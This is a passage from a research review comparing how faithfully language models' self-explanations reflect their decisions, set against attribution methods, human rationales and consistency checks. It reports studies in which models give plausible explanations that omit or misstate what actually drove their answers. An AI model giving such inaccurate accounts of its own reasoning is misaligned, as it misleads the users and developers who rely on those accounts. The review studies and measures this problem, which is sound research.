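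Their test had some of the weaknesses that Fayyaz and colleagues had found. When every token of a food recall was hidden, Gemma-2B always answered "biological", so the 30% of recalls it had originally given that label could never flip. Llama 3 replied in 83% of cases that the text was missing, which inflates the effect of masking because the output changes without a different decision about the food. The models also did poorly on the task itself, with F1 scores of 0.30 to 0.36 across the six hazards. The film reviews are the sounder comparison, since the models scored 0.89 to 0.95 on them, and there neither the word lists nor the attributions did better.

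Self-explanations did noticeably well when the least important tokens were masked first, because masking every token they had not named often left the label unchanged. Randl and colleagues warn against reading this as greater faithfulness. Gradient and attention methods often give high scores to punctuation and other tokens that hold a sentence together, which a model needs to process the text whatever label it predicts.

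They argue instead that self-explanations do well on these tests by imitating human judgement, since human rationales did equally well. The results from Fayyaz and colleagues fit this account. After fine-tuning, the human rationale flipped at least as many labels as every other method in eight of the nine combinations, although the annotators had never seen the models. A person can find the words that decide a model's answer by knowing which words ought to decide it, and a self-explanation can succeed in the same way. A high flip rate therefore shows that the words mattered, but not that the model has any information about its own computation.

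Randl and colleagues also asked the models to edit each text so that their answer would change. For the film reviews, 95% of Gemma-7B's edits and 94% of Llama 3's changed the answer, but for the food recalls only 41% and 29% did. Llama 3 often replaced "salmonella" with "E. coli", another biological hazard, which should not change the label. It had still found the important word, and a deletion test would have counted that in its favour.

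### The order in which words disappear

Brandl and Eberle come closest to a result in favour of self-explanations. In the 2026 version of their study, deleting the words that the model had named initially lowered its confidence faster than deleting the words with the highest attribution scores. The first deletions based on attribution scores removed formatting tokens, which had little effect. The study tested models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, and only on texts that they had classified correctly.

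The order in which words were deleted gave self-explanations an advantage in the comparison. The self-explanations were unranked lists of words, so Brandl and Eberle first deleted the listed word whose removal lowered the model's confidence most, then repeated this with the remaining listed words. They did the same for the human rationales. For the attributions, they deleted words in order of attribution score.

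Consider the review "a moving, funny film" again, with a probability of 0.95 for "positive". Suppose that it falls to 0.85 without "moving", to 0.60 without "funny" and to 0.40 without either, and that both explanations name these two adjectives:

| Words deleted | Attribution, which ranks "moving" first | Self-explanation, reordered by effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
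| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

After one deletion, the self-explanation looks more than three times as good as the attribution, with a drop of 0.35 compared with 0.10, although both contain the same words. After two deletions, the curves meet. Reordering helps only at the start of the curve, which is where the self-explanations scored better.

The reordering also adds information that was not in the model's list. Ordering five words this way takes up to 15 runs on altered texts (five for the first choice, four for the next and so on). This is occlusion restricted to the listed words, so the explanation being tested is part self-explanation and part attribution. Brandl and Eberle found that the drop was much smaller when they deleted the same words in random order.

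The experiment still supports the narrower claim that the models' lists contained words with a strong effect on the answer, since otherwise no order could have produced an early drop. To show that the lists were better than the attributions, the experiment would need to reorder the top attribution words by the same procedure, or compare the effects of removing each whole set, where order doesn't matter.

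Whether the attributions failed depends on what they are for. A marker that opens the text may have a large effect on the output, because the model has never worked without one, and in that case a high score is accurate. But the marker would have much the same effect for every text, so it doesn't help explain why the model classified a particular review as positive. An analyst can avoid the problem by ranking only the words of the review, as Fayyaz and colleagues did when they took rationales from the input text. That choice alone could change the result for gradient methods from poor to good.

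### Entity resolution with newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) is a large comparison that includes newer ones. Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. The study tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets.

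Each model gave its answer and a score for every part of the two records in a single reply. The researchers tried a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a prompt with ten worked examples that included explanations. They compared the scores with those of two attribution methods built for this task, LEMON (a variant of LIME) and CERTA. CERTA takes a record that gets the opposite answer, copies its values into the original record until the model's answer changes, and scores each field by how often it had to be changed.

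To test a ranking, Teofili and colleagues removed the top 10% of the features, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%, and calculated the area under the curve of the model's F1 score, where lower is better. The averages over the ten datasets were:

| Model | Unit scored | Self-explanations, by prompt | LEMON | CERTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | Whole fields | 0.15–0.24 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Single words | 0.13–0.19 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

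Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern, and every comparison between a self-explanation and an attribution method was statistically significant. Both kinds of explanation had higher scores on the hardest dataset, which has 105 fields in each record, but self-explanations were still worse on average.

Some of the published scores must be copies of others and need checking. For LEMON, CERTA and two related methods, the scores on whole fields with Claude are identical to those on single words with ChatGPT-5 on every dataset, and the scores with Llama are the same for whole fields and single words. The two rows in the table come from sets of scores that are not repeated, and both show a wide gap.

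The design also makes a wide gap unsurprising, because CERTA and LEMON have the same advantage on this test as occlusion and LIME. A gradient method, which makes no trial runs, might also have scored worse than CERTA.

Self-explanations also changed with the wording of the request. Claude's rankings of fields under different prompts had an average correlation of only 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for ChatGPT-5. Some of this variation may reflect real changes in how the model reaches its answer, since a new prompt can alter that process, but a user has no way to know which ranking to believe.

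The rankings were still useful. Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid method, ELLMER, that collects the features named most often under the three prompts and uses CERTA or LEMON to test changes to only those features. When the features are single words, it starts with five. With Claude, the CERTA version scored 0.05, close to the 0.03 of CERTA alone, and used far less computation. If the self-explanations had regularly omitted the decisive words, restricting the search to the words they included should have done more harm. So they seem to have included most of the right words but in the wrong order, which agrees with what happened when Brandl and Eberle reordered theirs.

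### Larger models

A model's size has some effect on how well it explains itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026) examines edits that models write to change their own answers, and reports that success depends mainly on scale. Larger models' edits changed the models' decisions more often and increasingly targeted the evidence that people had marked. Guiding the edits with a rationale made them smaller and closer to human judgement but less faithful, so an explanation can become more convincing while becoming less accurate.

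*Mind the Gap*, a follow-up by Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), added a third task and tested models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, the word lists still agreed well with human judgement but did not fully follow the model's decision process. The researchers describe the lists as the model's guess at an explanation, based on its training data. The edits often failed to change the answer, but having the model write several and keeping one that worked solved this. Finding a working edit was on average 16 times faster than computing SHAP values.

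With that remedy, the explanation is reliable because a researcher has rerun the model on each edit and discarded the failures, regardless of what the model knew when it wrote the edit. The same is true of ELLMER.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in so many ways at once that their results can't simply be counted for and against:

| Study | Fine-tuned | Answers tested | Attribution methods | Number of words removed | Order of self-explained words | Result |
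|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayyaz and colleagues | Before and after | All | Attention, gradients | At most as many as in the human rationale | None needed | Attribution, clearest on e-SNLI |
| Huang and colleagues | No | All | Occlusion, LIME | One word, a fifth of the words, or a curve | By the model's scores, ties at random | No clear winner |
| Randl and colleagues (2024) | No | All | Attention with gradients, gradients | A fifth of the tokens at a time | Random | No advantage for attribution |
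| Brandl and Eberle | No | Correct only | LRP, Input×Gradient | A curve | By measured effect | Self-explanation, at the start of the curve |
| Teofili and colleagues | No | All | CERTA, LEMON | 10% to 90% | By the model's scores | Attribution |

The choice of attribution method explains much of the pattern. Methods that rerun the model on altered text won easily in the entity-resolution study, where the test resembled the method and the models gave firm yes-or-no answers on many records. With ChatGPT in 2023, these methods had only a rounded confidence score to work with, and the advantage disappeared. The test doesn't resemble gradient methods in this way, so their large win on e-SNLI is more interesting evidence that attributions can reflect a decision better than self-explanations do. But that win came from fine-tuned models whose word lists may have been unusually poor. Without fine-tuning,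 gradient methods won on MedicalBios for two models and lost for a third, matched self-explanations on film reviews, and did poorly at first where formatting tokens received the highest scores.

Testing only correct answers can favour self-explanations. A model that answers correctly has often relied on the words a person would expect, so a plausible list will contain them. The plausible words and the influential words are more likely to differ when the model is wrong. Teofili and colleagues found that, under the two prompts without worked examples, Claude's self-explanations scored 0.47 and 0.48 better on correct answers than on incorrect ones, a gap larger than any in their comparison of methods. With worked examples, the gap shrank to 0.09. It was at most 0.05 for ChatGPT-5 and Llama, so the effect depends on the model. For CERTA, the gap was close to zero.

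One reason to leave out wrong answers is that a model that guesses may have no stable basis for its answer. Fayyaz and colleagues object that this can discard more than half of a dataset. It also discards the cases where people most need an explanation, since developers use explanations to find the causes of errors.

The studies also worded their requests differently, which affects what counts as a self-explanation. Randl and colleagues asked the model what had influenced its assessment, in the same conversation where it had just given one. Fayyaz and colleagues' prompt stated the label as a fact, without telling the model that the label was its own answer. If the label was wrong, the model had to find support for it without knowing where it came from. The researchers computed the attributions, however, from the classification prompt that had produced the answer. Part of the advantage of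 attributions in Fayyaz and colleagues' experiment may therefore arise because the attributions explained the model's decision, while the model was asked only to explain a label.

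## Agreement with human rationales as a substitute for faithfulness

Deletion tests give mixed results, and a simpler way to judge an explanation is to check whether it names the words a person would name. Several datasets already include human rationales, and the comparison requires no extra runs of the model. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, give an example from a review containing the words "used to be my favorite". The inventors of one attribution method argued that it was better than others because only it scored "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, as people would.

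Rationale alignment, the overlap between a model's rationale and a human one, measures plausibility. Treating it as a measure of faithfulness too requires assuming that the model bases its decisions on the same words as people do.

### What the annotators mark

Human rationales depend on the instructions annotators receive as well as the text. Camburu and colleagues encouraged the e-SNLI workers to mark the less obvious words and to skip parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats. For neutral pairs, workers could mark words only in the hypothesis. If a model relies on a word in the premise to label a pair neutral, a faithful rationale will include that word, which lowers its agreement with the human rationale.

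People also disagree with each other about rationales. DeYoung and colleagues compared each e-SNLI annotator with the majority of three and found an average F1 of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. Each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises the score. For yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the figure was 0.62. A model's rationale that scores below 1 may therefore be as close to the human rationale as another person's.

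### Scoring the soccer pair

Let *R* be the model's rationale and *H* the human one. Precision is the share of the model's words that people also marked, and recall is the share of the human words that the model found. Token F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|*R* ∩ *H*| / (|*R*| + |*H*|)

The soccer pair has 13 words, and the human rationale is [Five, ten]. Fayyaz and colleagues mark every word in the text that appears in the model's list, so "children" counts twice because it occurs in both sentences. GPT-4 Turbo's list, [children, ten], gives three marked words, of which only "ten" is in the human rationale. Its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 2/5 = 0.40.

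Cohen's kappa asks how much better the agreement is than chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of words on which the model and the annotators agree, whether both marked the word or both left it out. The chance level, *p*ₑ, is the agreement to expect if each had marked the same number of words at random. GPT-4 Turbo and the annotators agree on "ten" and on nine unmarked words, so *p*ₒ = 10/13 = 0.77. By chance they would agree on

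*p*ₑ = (3/13 × 2/13) + (10/13 × 11/13) = 0.69

of the words, which gives κ = 0.26.

| Rationale | Words marked | Shared with [Five, ten] | F1 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B: Five children, ten children | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo: children, ten | 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B: children, playing | 4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.26 |
| Every word in the pair | 13 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Marking every word doesn't show which ones matter. Its kappa is zero, but its F1 is 0.27 because F1 doesn't correct for chance. If a model randomly picks as many words as the annotators marked, its expected F1 equals the share of the text they marked. That share varies with the label: *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) found that people marked close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs but only 16% in neutral pairs. Random words would therefore have an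 F1 of about 0.40 on entailment pairs and 0.16 on neutral pairs, with a kappa near zero on both.

An F1 score is hard to interpret without a random baseline. Fayyaz and colleagues report random baselines of 27 for e-SNLI and 22 for MedicalBios, on a scale of 0 to 100. Brandl and Eberle use kappa instead for this reason.

Neither F1 nor kappa accounts for redundant evidence. If a person marks "great" in "great, superb" and the model names "superb", F1 is 0 and kappa is −1, their lowest possible values, even if the model would have made the same prediction from either word alone.

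### From alignment to faithfulness

Written out, the argument for using alignment as a test of faithfulness is:

1. People mark the words that justify the correct label.
2. A model that does the task well relies on the same words.
3. A rationale that matches the human one therefore names the words the model relied on.

The first premise is roughly true, because the annotators were asked to justify the label. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes human explanations as stories that people construct afterwards to justify their actions. If that is right, a rationale may not show how even the annotator decided, but the premise requires only that it justify the label.

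Annotators sometimes leave out necessary words. In an example from Carton and colleagues, a model checks the claim that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The human rationale omits the album's title, and when the model was given only that rationale, its probability for the original label fell by 0.995.

The second premise is the weak one. Ju and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, and it answered 65.7% correctly. When they deleted the questions, the model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of all cases, and in 68.4% of the cases it had originally answered correctly. People would mark words in the question as essential, but a faithful explanation of many of these answers would leave those words out.

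### Shortcuts and wrong answers

A shortcut can also produce a high alignment score. Suppose the premise is "A man plays guitar" and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". A person would mark [plays, sleeping] to justify a contradiction. If a model has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever "sleeping" appears, its faithful rationale is [sleeping], which has an F1 of 0.67 against the person's rationale. This equals Mistral's score on the soccer pair, even though the shortcut ignores the premise. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) mentions a similar shortcut in the corpus behind e-SNLI, where words about animals and the outdoors are much more common in entailment pairs.

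When the model is wrong, the human rationale justifies a different label from the one the model chose. If a model calls the soccer pair neutral because the hypothesis doesn't mention soccer, a faithful rationale might be [soccer], which scores zero against [Five, ten]. Jacovi and Goldberg say that tests of faithfulness should not use the correct labels, because an explanation method has to work for wrong answers too. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) reports that language models' explanations differ systematically between correct and incorrect predictions, so a result for correct answers may not hold for incorrect ones.

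Fayyaz and colleagues showed each model the correct label when measuring alignment with human rationales and its own predicted label when measuring faithfulness. This avoids the mismatch between labels in the alignment test, but only by changing what the model has to explain. The open models got most e-SNLI pairs wrong before fine-tuning, so their alignment scores there are mostly for explanations of answers they did not give.

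Llama-2 is an extreme case. Before fine-tuning, its e-SNLI labels hardly depended on the sentences, yet its prompted word lists had an alignment with human rationales of up to 50.9 in the June 2024 version of the paper, almost twice the random baseline. Its attention weights reached 48.7, so computed scores can also match human rationales when the input hardly affects the label. The model can attend to "Five" and "ten" without either word affecting the label.

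### Models trained on human explanations

Agreement with human rationales is even weaker evidence of faithfulness if the explainer learned from human explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate component learns to write explanations from examples written by people. This component will produce plausible text, but nothing in its training ties that text to the model's decision.

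Attention can also be trained to agree with human rationales. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) describes how to turn the e-SNLI highlights into a target of 1 or 0 for each word and train a model's attention to match it. If the attention then agrees with the highlights, this shows that the training worked, but not that the model's label depends on the highlighted words.

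Results for an older design separate alignment from faithfulness more clearly. One network selects words from the text, and a second predicts the label from those words. DeYoung and colleagues regard such explanations as faithful by construction, since the second network receives only the selection. *Why do you think that?* (2020) reports results for this design with and without human rationales in the training data. On FEVER, adding them raised the alignment of the selected words from 0.0 to 23.4, while the task F1 score only rose from 71.8 to 71.9. Both versions predicted the label from the selected words alone, so by that standard they were equally faithful.

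Large language models have not usually had this kind of targeted training, but their training data includes a vast amount of text in which people explain things. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes this as a key reason their explanations sound convincing. Brandl and Eberle add that the training data for the models they tested probably included the film reviews and may have included the human rationales.

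### Two versions of one comparison

In the June 2024 version of the study by Fayyaz and colleagues, prompting agreed better with human rationales than attribution did, but in the October 2024 revision, attribution agreed better in most cases. In both versions, attribution was generally more faithful after fine-tuning.

The June scores before fine-tuning show how much the first conclusion depended on one dataset. The table gives the better of two prompts and the best of three attribution methods, with every method aiming for the same number of words as the human rationale:

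| Model | e-SNLI, prompting | e-SNLI, attribution | MedicalBios, prompting | MedicalBios, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.0 | 46.1 | 48.4 | 41.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.9 | 48.7 | 52.2 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7 | 44.8 | 58.9 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 55.8 | – | 59.3 | – |
| Random words | 27 | 27 | 22 | 22 |

On e-SNLI, prompting and attribution agreed with human rationales about equally for the three open models, but on MedicalBios, prompting led by 7 to 19 points. A model can find words like "surgical" and "MRCS" from general knowledge once the prompt identifies the person as a surgeon.

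The revision added FEVER, where the open models' prompted rationales matched human rationales less well than random words did. This could be partly because the human rationales on FEVER are whole stretches of text. Suppose that a passage has 300 words and people marked 60. Sixty random words would include 12 of these on average, for an F1 of 0.20. A model that named ten words, five of them in the marked stretch, would score 2 × 5 / (10 + 60) = 0.14. Half of its words would be marked, compared with a fifth of the random ones, but its F1 would be lower because it named so few.

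The prompts also differed. The June version tried two wordings and three rules for the number of words: let the model decide, set a fixed percentage of the text, or give the model the length of the human rationale. The revision used only the last rule, so there were no longer several prompts from which to pick the best score.

The effect of fine-tuning also changed between versions. In June, fine-tuning barely changed the alignment of Llama-2's lists on e-SNLI (50.9 before and 50.6 after), and across models the gains outnumbered the losses. In the October revision, fine-tuning lowered Llama-3's alignment on the same dataset almost to the random baseline. The listed words flipped more labels than random words for all three fine-tuned models in June, but not for Mistral and Llama-3 in October, so the new prompts or training probably made the lists worse.

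The effect was more consistent for attribution. In the revision, the alignment of Input×Gradient rose with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98 for Mistral on e-SNLI, compared with −0.35 for prompting. The June version gives an example from Llama-2. After fine-tuning, Input×Gradient picked out the same words as the annotators, "dog" and "cat" in one pair and "grazes" and "touching" in another, although the training data contained labels but no rationales.

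This supports the second premise for attributions from a model that has learned the task. As Mistral improved, the words that affected its answer became more like the ones people marked. If its self-explanations had followed its decision process, they should have changed in the same direction. They did not, but this may only be because fine-tuning made the model worse at writing lists.

The June results are a counterexample to using alignment with human rationales as a substitute for faithfulness. Of the two kinds of explanation, prompting aligned better but did worse in the faithfulness test.

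### Why human words flip more labels

Masking the human rationale often changed more labels than masking the words from the model's own explanation. In the June results for fine-tuned models, with the same word limit for each, human rationales beat the prompted lists in all six combinations of model and dataset, and beat the best attribution method in four. The revision gave a similar result.

One reason is that the models had learned to reproduce human labels. Without "Five" and "ten", the soccer pair is no longer a contradiction, so an accurate model should change its answer. When Carton and colleagues removed random words from e-SNLI rationales, the remaining words quickly became less sufficient, which suggests that people choose words that depend on each other. A gradient method scores each word separately and may miss such combinations.

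The prompted lists were also sometimes too short, but this explains little of the difference in June. When Fayyaz and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models for five words on e-SNLI, they could mask 4.7 or 4.8 on average. When they asked for ten, they could mask only 7.4 to 9.1.

The result shows that the models' lists sometimes missed the most influential words, since another list of the same length flipped more labels. But this result doesn't show that people understood how the model decided. In the guitar example, masking [plays, sleeping] would flip the label of a model that reacted only to "sleeping", so the human rationale would pass the test even though the model never compared the two activities.

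Flip rates also don't measure sufficiency, which is whether the rationale alone is enough to support the model's prediction. Human rationales often do poorly on this. Carton and colleagues give an example in which a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" on it in the hypothesis. The human rationale is [sits, laying]. Removing these two words lowered the model's probability for its label by 0.999, but keeping only these words lowered it by 0.998, so the prediction depended on them and on something else in the input.

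Carton and colleagues ran such tests on six datasets with four kinds of model, of which RoBERTa was the most accurate. On e-SNLI, RoBERTa's probability fell by an average of 0.23 when it was given only the human rationale. In five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler models such as logistic regression or random forests. However, removing the human rationale affected RoBERTa more than it affected the simpler models. A more accurate model may depend more on the words people mark and still be unable to answer from those words alone.

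### Agreement by task

Brandl and Eberle measured how closely their four models' self-explanations agreed with human rationales, again using only correctly classified texts. The models look for signs of a particular abuse in news reports for the forced-labour task, and judge whether statements from Wikipedia support or refute a claim for the climate task.

| Task | κ between people and models | Models' macro F1 on the task |
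|---|---|---|
| Film reviews in English, Danish and Italian | Mostly 0.4–0.6, lowest 0.31 | 0.84–1.00 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12–0.17 | 0.25–0.57 |
| Forced labour: abusive working and living conditions | 0.19–0.27 | 0.37–0.60 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.21–0.48 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.27–0.41 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Climate claims | 0.12–0.24 | 0.40–0.54 |

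Agreement tends to be higher on tasks that the models do well, as the second premise would predict, but these tasks also have clearer keywords. An article about excessive overtime will probably contain "hours" and "day", while abuse of vulnerability can be implicit in an account of someone's life. Clear keywords make it easier for a model to classify a text and to choose the same words as a human annotator, whatever it used to reach its answer.

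Comparing models on the same task gives less support to the premise. Brandl and Eberle found that Gemma3 and Llama3 agreed most with people on the forced-labour articles overall, even though Gemma3 had the lowest accuracy on the first two forced-labour tasks.

The models scored low on the climate claims, but the three human annotators also had an average kappa of only 0.36 with one another, even though the researchers had instructed them personally. A model with 0.24 may not be much further from the human rationale than one annotator is from another. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because the researchers scored the models' rationales against an average of all three annotators.

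A low kappa did not mean that a self-explanation was unfaithful either. Brandl and Eberle's deletion test reordered the words the models named and the human rationales in the same way. In the forced-labour articles, the models' words were overall at least as influential as the human rationales, particularly among the first 10% of tokens removed. People often marked words about experiences, such as "victims" and "children", while the models favoured facts such as places and quantities. A long article can contain enough evidence of each kind to support the same answer.

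### When alignment is informative

Alignment with human rationales is most informative about a model when the explanation could not have been copied from people. Ju and colleagues concede that gradient and deletion methods use no human annotations, so if their scores resemble human rationales, the resemblance may come from the model's own reasoning. A strong example comes from *Why do you think that?*, where a model designed to select a single sentence of evidence, and trained without human rationales, reached an alignment of 73.7 on FEVER while scoring 90.1 on the task. The model must therefore have found much of the same evidence as people by learning to predict the labels.

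Even then, a developer has to check that the model's answers depend on the text, unlike those of Llama-2 before fine-tuning, and that a shortcut would not pick out the same words. The developer can test for the shortcut in the guitar example by changing the premise to "A man sleeps" and seeing whether the model still answers "contradiction". If it does, the alignment score was misleading.

Low agreement between an attribution and human rationales can be a useful warning. If people mark words in both the premise and the hypothesis but the attribution gives weight only to the hypothesis, the developer has a reason to look for a shortcut. Rejecting the attribution because it differs from the human rationales would be a mistake, since it may reveal the fault that the developer needs to correct.

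Agreement with human rationales measures only how plausible a self-explanation is, unless another test connects the words it lists to the model's answer. The model can produce a human-like rationale from what it knows about the task, even for a label it did not choose. Prompting for more human-like explanations can also lower faithfulness, as in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*.

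## Consistency checks that put the explanation back to the model

A consistency check tests whether a model's explanation is consistent with the model's other behaviour. Madsen and colleagues designed one for self-explanations that needs neither human rationales nor the model's probabilities. A researcher alters the text in the way the explanation implies and has the model classify it again. Deletion tests already do this for lists of words. The consistency check also covers redactions and edits that the model writes, and it allows "cannot tell" as an answer.

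### The protocol

The check has four steps:

1. The model classifies a text.
2. The model writes an explanation, which is a word list, a redaction or a counterfactual edit.
3. The researcher prepares the altered text that the explanation implies.
4. In a new session, the model classifies the altered text, using the same prompt as in step 1.

| Explanation | What the model has to do | Altered text | The explanation passes if the model answers |
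|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | List the words without which nobody could determine the label | The original, with a redaction mark in place of each listed word | "unknown" |
| Redaction | Copy the text and replace the important words with redaction marks | The model's copy | "unknown" |
| Counterfactual edit | Change the label with as few edits as possible | The model's edited text | The label that the edit was meant to produce |

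When a task involves two texts, Madsen's group alters only the first. For the soccer pair, the list [Five] would turn the premise into "[REDACTED] children playing soccer chase after a ball". Nobody can then tell whether there are ten children, so the model should answer "unknown". The list [soccer, ball] would fail because it leaves the contradiction in place. Replacing "Five" with "Ten" should change the answer to entailment.

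The "unknown" answer is necessary because masking words removes the evidence for one label without adding evidence for another. Masking the critical words in a negative review, for example, doesn't make it positive. If the model had to pick one of the two labels, it would guess, and a good explanation would fail the check whenever the guess matched the original answer. ChatGPT's refusals to classify fragments had been a nuisance for Huang's group, but Madsen's group counted such responses as a pass. The redaction mark also shows the model that something is missing. Simply deleting "ten" from the soccer pair would leave a complete sentence that supports a different label.

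The new session is necessary because a chat model reads the whole conversation before it answers. If the conversation still contains the request to make a review positive, the model may call the edited review positive because of that request.

In the example of the rejected job applicant, the model makes and explains its decision in the same conversation. In the examples from the main experiment, however, the explanation request also opens a new session and doesn't mention the model's answer. The model receives a review and an instruction to make it positive, which anyone could follow without knowing how the model had classified the review.

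### Results by model, task and explanation

Madsen and colleagues tested Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral-7B, all from 2023. The tasks were film reviews from IMDB, two sets of multiple-choice questions about short stories (bAbI-1 and MCTest), and RTE, which asks whether one text implies another. The results differed by type of explanation:

| Explanation | Llama 2 | Mistral | Falcon |
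|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 70B faithful only on RTE and bAbI-1; 7B very poor | Far better than the other models on film reviews | 7B very poor |
| Redaction | 70B much the same as for word lists | – | 40B the best model on film reviews and MCTest, but worse than 7B on bAbI-1 |
| Counterfactual edit | Consistently faithful only on film reviews | Consistently faithful only on film reviews | Poor on every task |

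No model was reliable on every task, and a model that passed with one type of explanation could fail with another on the same texts. For example, Llama 2 could turn a negative review into a positive one but was poor at listing the words that made it negative. The bAbI-1 stories are unsurprisingly easy, because only two words in each story matter for the answer, a person and a place.

Madsen's group also varied the prompts for Llama 2-70B. They asked for the sentiment of a text, the sentiment "you" would assign or the sentiment "a human" would assign, and combined each version with two wordings of the explanation request. The pass rates hardly changed, except for edits on the multiple-choice tasks, where asking for some other answer is less specific than asking for a particular one. The researchers concluded that users should not trust self-explanations in general, because nobody can know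 in advance which combination of model, task and explanation will work.

### Reasons that the explanation leaves out

An explanation can pass this check and still omit an influence on the answer. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, looked for such omissions in free-text explanations. They trained a second network to insert words into the input until the model's answer changed. They counted the model's explanation of its new answer as unfaithful if it contained none of the inserted words.

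In one example, the premise describes a musician in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answers neutral and explains that not all men are tall. When the network changes the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answers contradiction and explains that a man is not a tall person. Adding the colour changed the answer, but the explanation is still about height. This test uses the same logic as the hint experiments, but inserts an ordinary word instead of a hint.

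Atanasova and colleagues tested four versions of T5-base, a small language model that they had fine-tuned to answer and explain. They used e-SNLI, commonsense questions from CoS-E, and ComVE, where the model has to say which of two sentences defies common sense. The ranges cover the four versions and combine the trained network's insertions with random adjectives and adverbs:

| Dataset | Texts where an insertion changed the answer | Of these, explanation omitted the insertion | Share of all texts |
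|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The last column does not estimate how many of the models' explanations are unfaithful. The search tried four insertions at each of four positions, so a longer search would have found more failures. The test can also reject a good explanation because it doesn't repeat the inserted word. If that word is "blue", for example, "The suit is black" still gives the right reason for the contradiction. The researchers read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases of the inserted words, so this probably happened rarely with T5.

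A model could avoid the test by repeating the whole input in its explanation. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) reports that a later, correlation-based version of the test is highly sensitive to how much a model writes. It proposes a score that accounts for how well a model balances brevity against completeness.

### Inputs rebuilt from an explanation

Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether the stated reasons were enough to produce the answer. Explanations in e-SNLI usually follow a pattern such as "X is the same as Y", so they used X as a new premise and Y as a new hypothesis. If the explanation is faithful, the model should give the same answer as before.

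One model labeled a pair neutral and gave the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." But when given the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", it answered entailment, which contradicts that explanation.

The researchers could rebuild inputs for 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI pairs, and 17% to 24% of the rebuilt inputs led to a different answer. For ComVE, they could rebuild an input for every pair by replacing the sensible sentence with the explanation, and 23% to 40% of the explanations failed the test.

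Rebuilding an input requires explanations with a predictable form, and the researchers found no way to do it for CoS-E. Nguyen and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model write the new inputs. Their measure, self-consistent sufficiency, works as follows:

1. The model answers the original input *x* and writes an explanation *e*.
2. A further prompt gives the model the explanation and asks for alternative inputs *x*′ that it could also explain.
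3. The model answers each alternative input.
4. The researchers compare these answers with the original one.

The explanation is sufficient if knowing it predicts the answer as well as knowing the input does:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*′) × *q*(*x*′ | *e*)

Here *q*(*x*′ | *e*) is the probability that the model writes the alternative *x*′ when given the explanation *e*. For a feature attribution, the alternatives would be all inputs that share the selected words. A free-text explanation selects no words, so the alternatives are inputs that could have the same explanation.

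Suppose a model gives the soccer pair a 0.95 probability of contradiction and explains, "The sentences give different numbers of children." One alternative might have three children swimming in the premise and eight in the hypothesis, and the model again gives contradiction 0.95. Another might have ten children in the premise and five in the hypothesis. The model may give this one only 0.15, because any group of ten children includes five. If the two kinds of alternative are equally common, the average probability is 0.55, and the explanation is insufficient because it doesn't state that the second number has to be larger.

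If the model happened to write only alternatives with the larger number second, the average would be 0.95 and the same explanation would be sufficient. Nguyen and colleagues proved that this can happen for any explanation that leaves the model's output open. They found that explanations are generally insufficient even in a favourable setting, where the model wrote the alternatives itself. The scores were only weakly related to the model's size or accuracy, but the researchers could predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal state at the last token, which might help developers find or train better explanations.

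This measure also has a loophole, because an explanation that only restated the answer could in principle score well. For example, a model asked for inputs that fit "these sentences contradict each other" will write contradictory sentences and then label them as contradictions.

### Training a model to pass

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tried to raise pass rates through training in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They used two Tulu-2 models, which are based on Llama 2, and had them classify the sentiment of tweets, the relation between sentences in the pairs used in e-SNLI, and the topics of news headlines.

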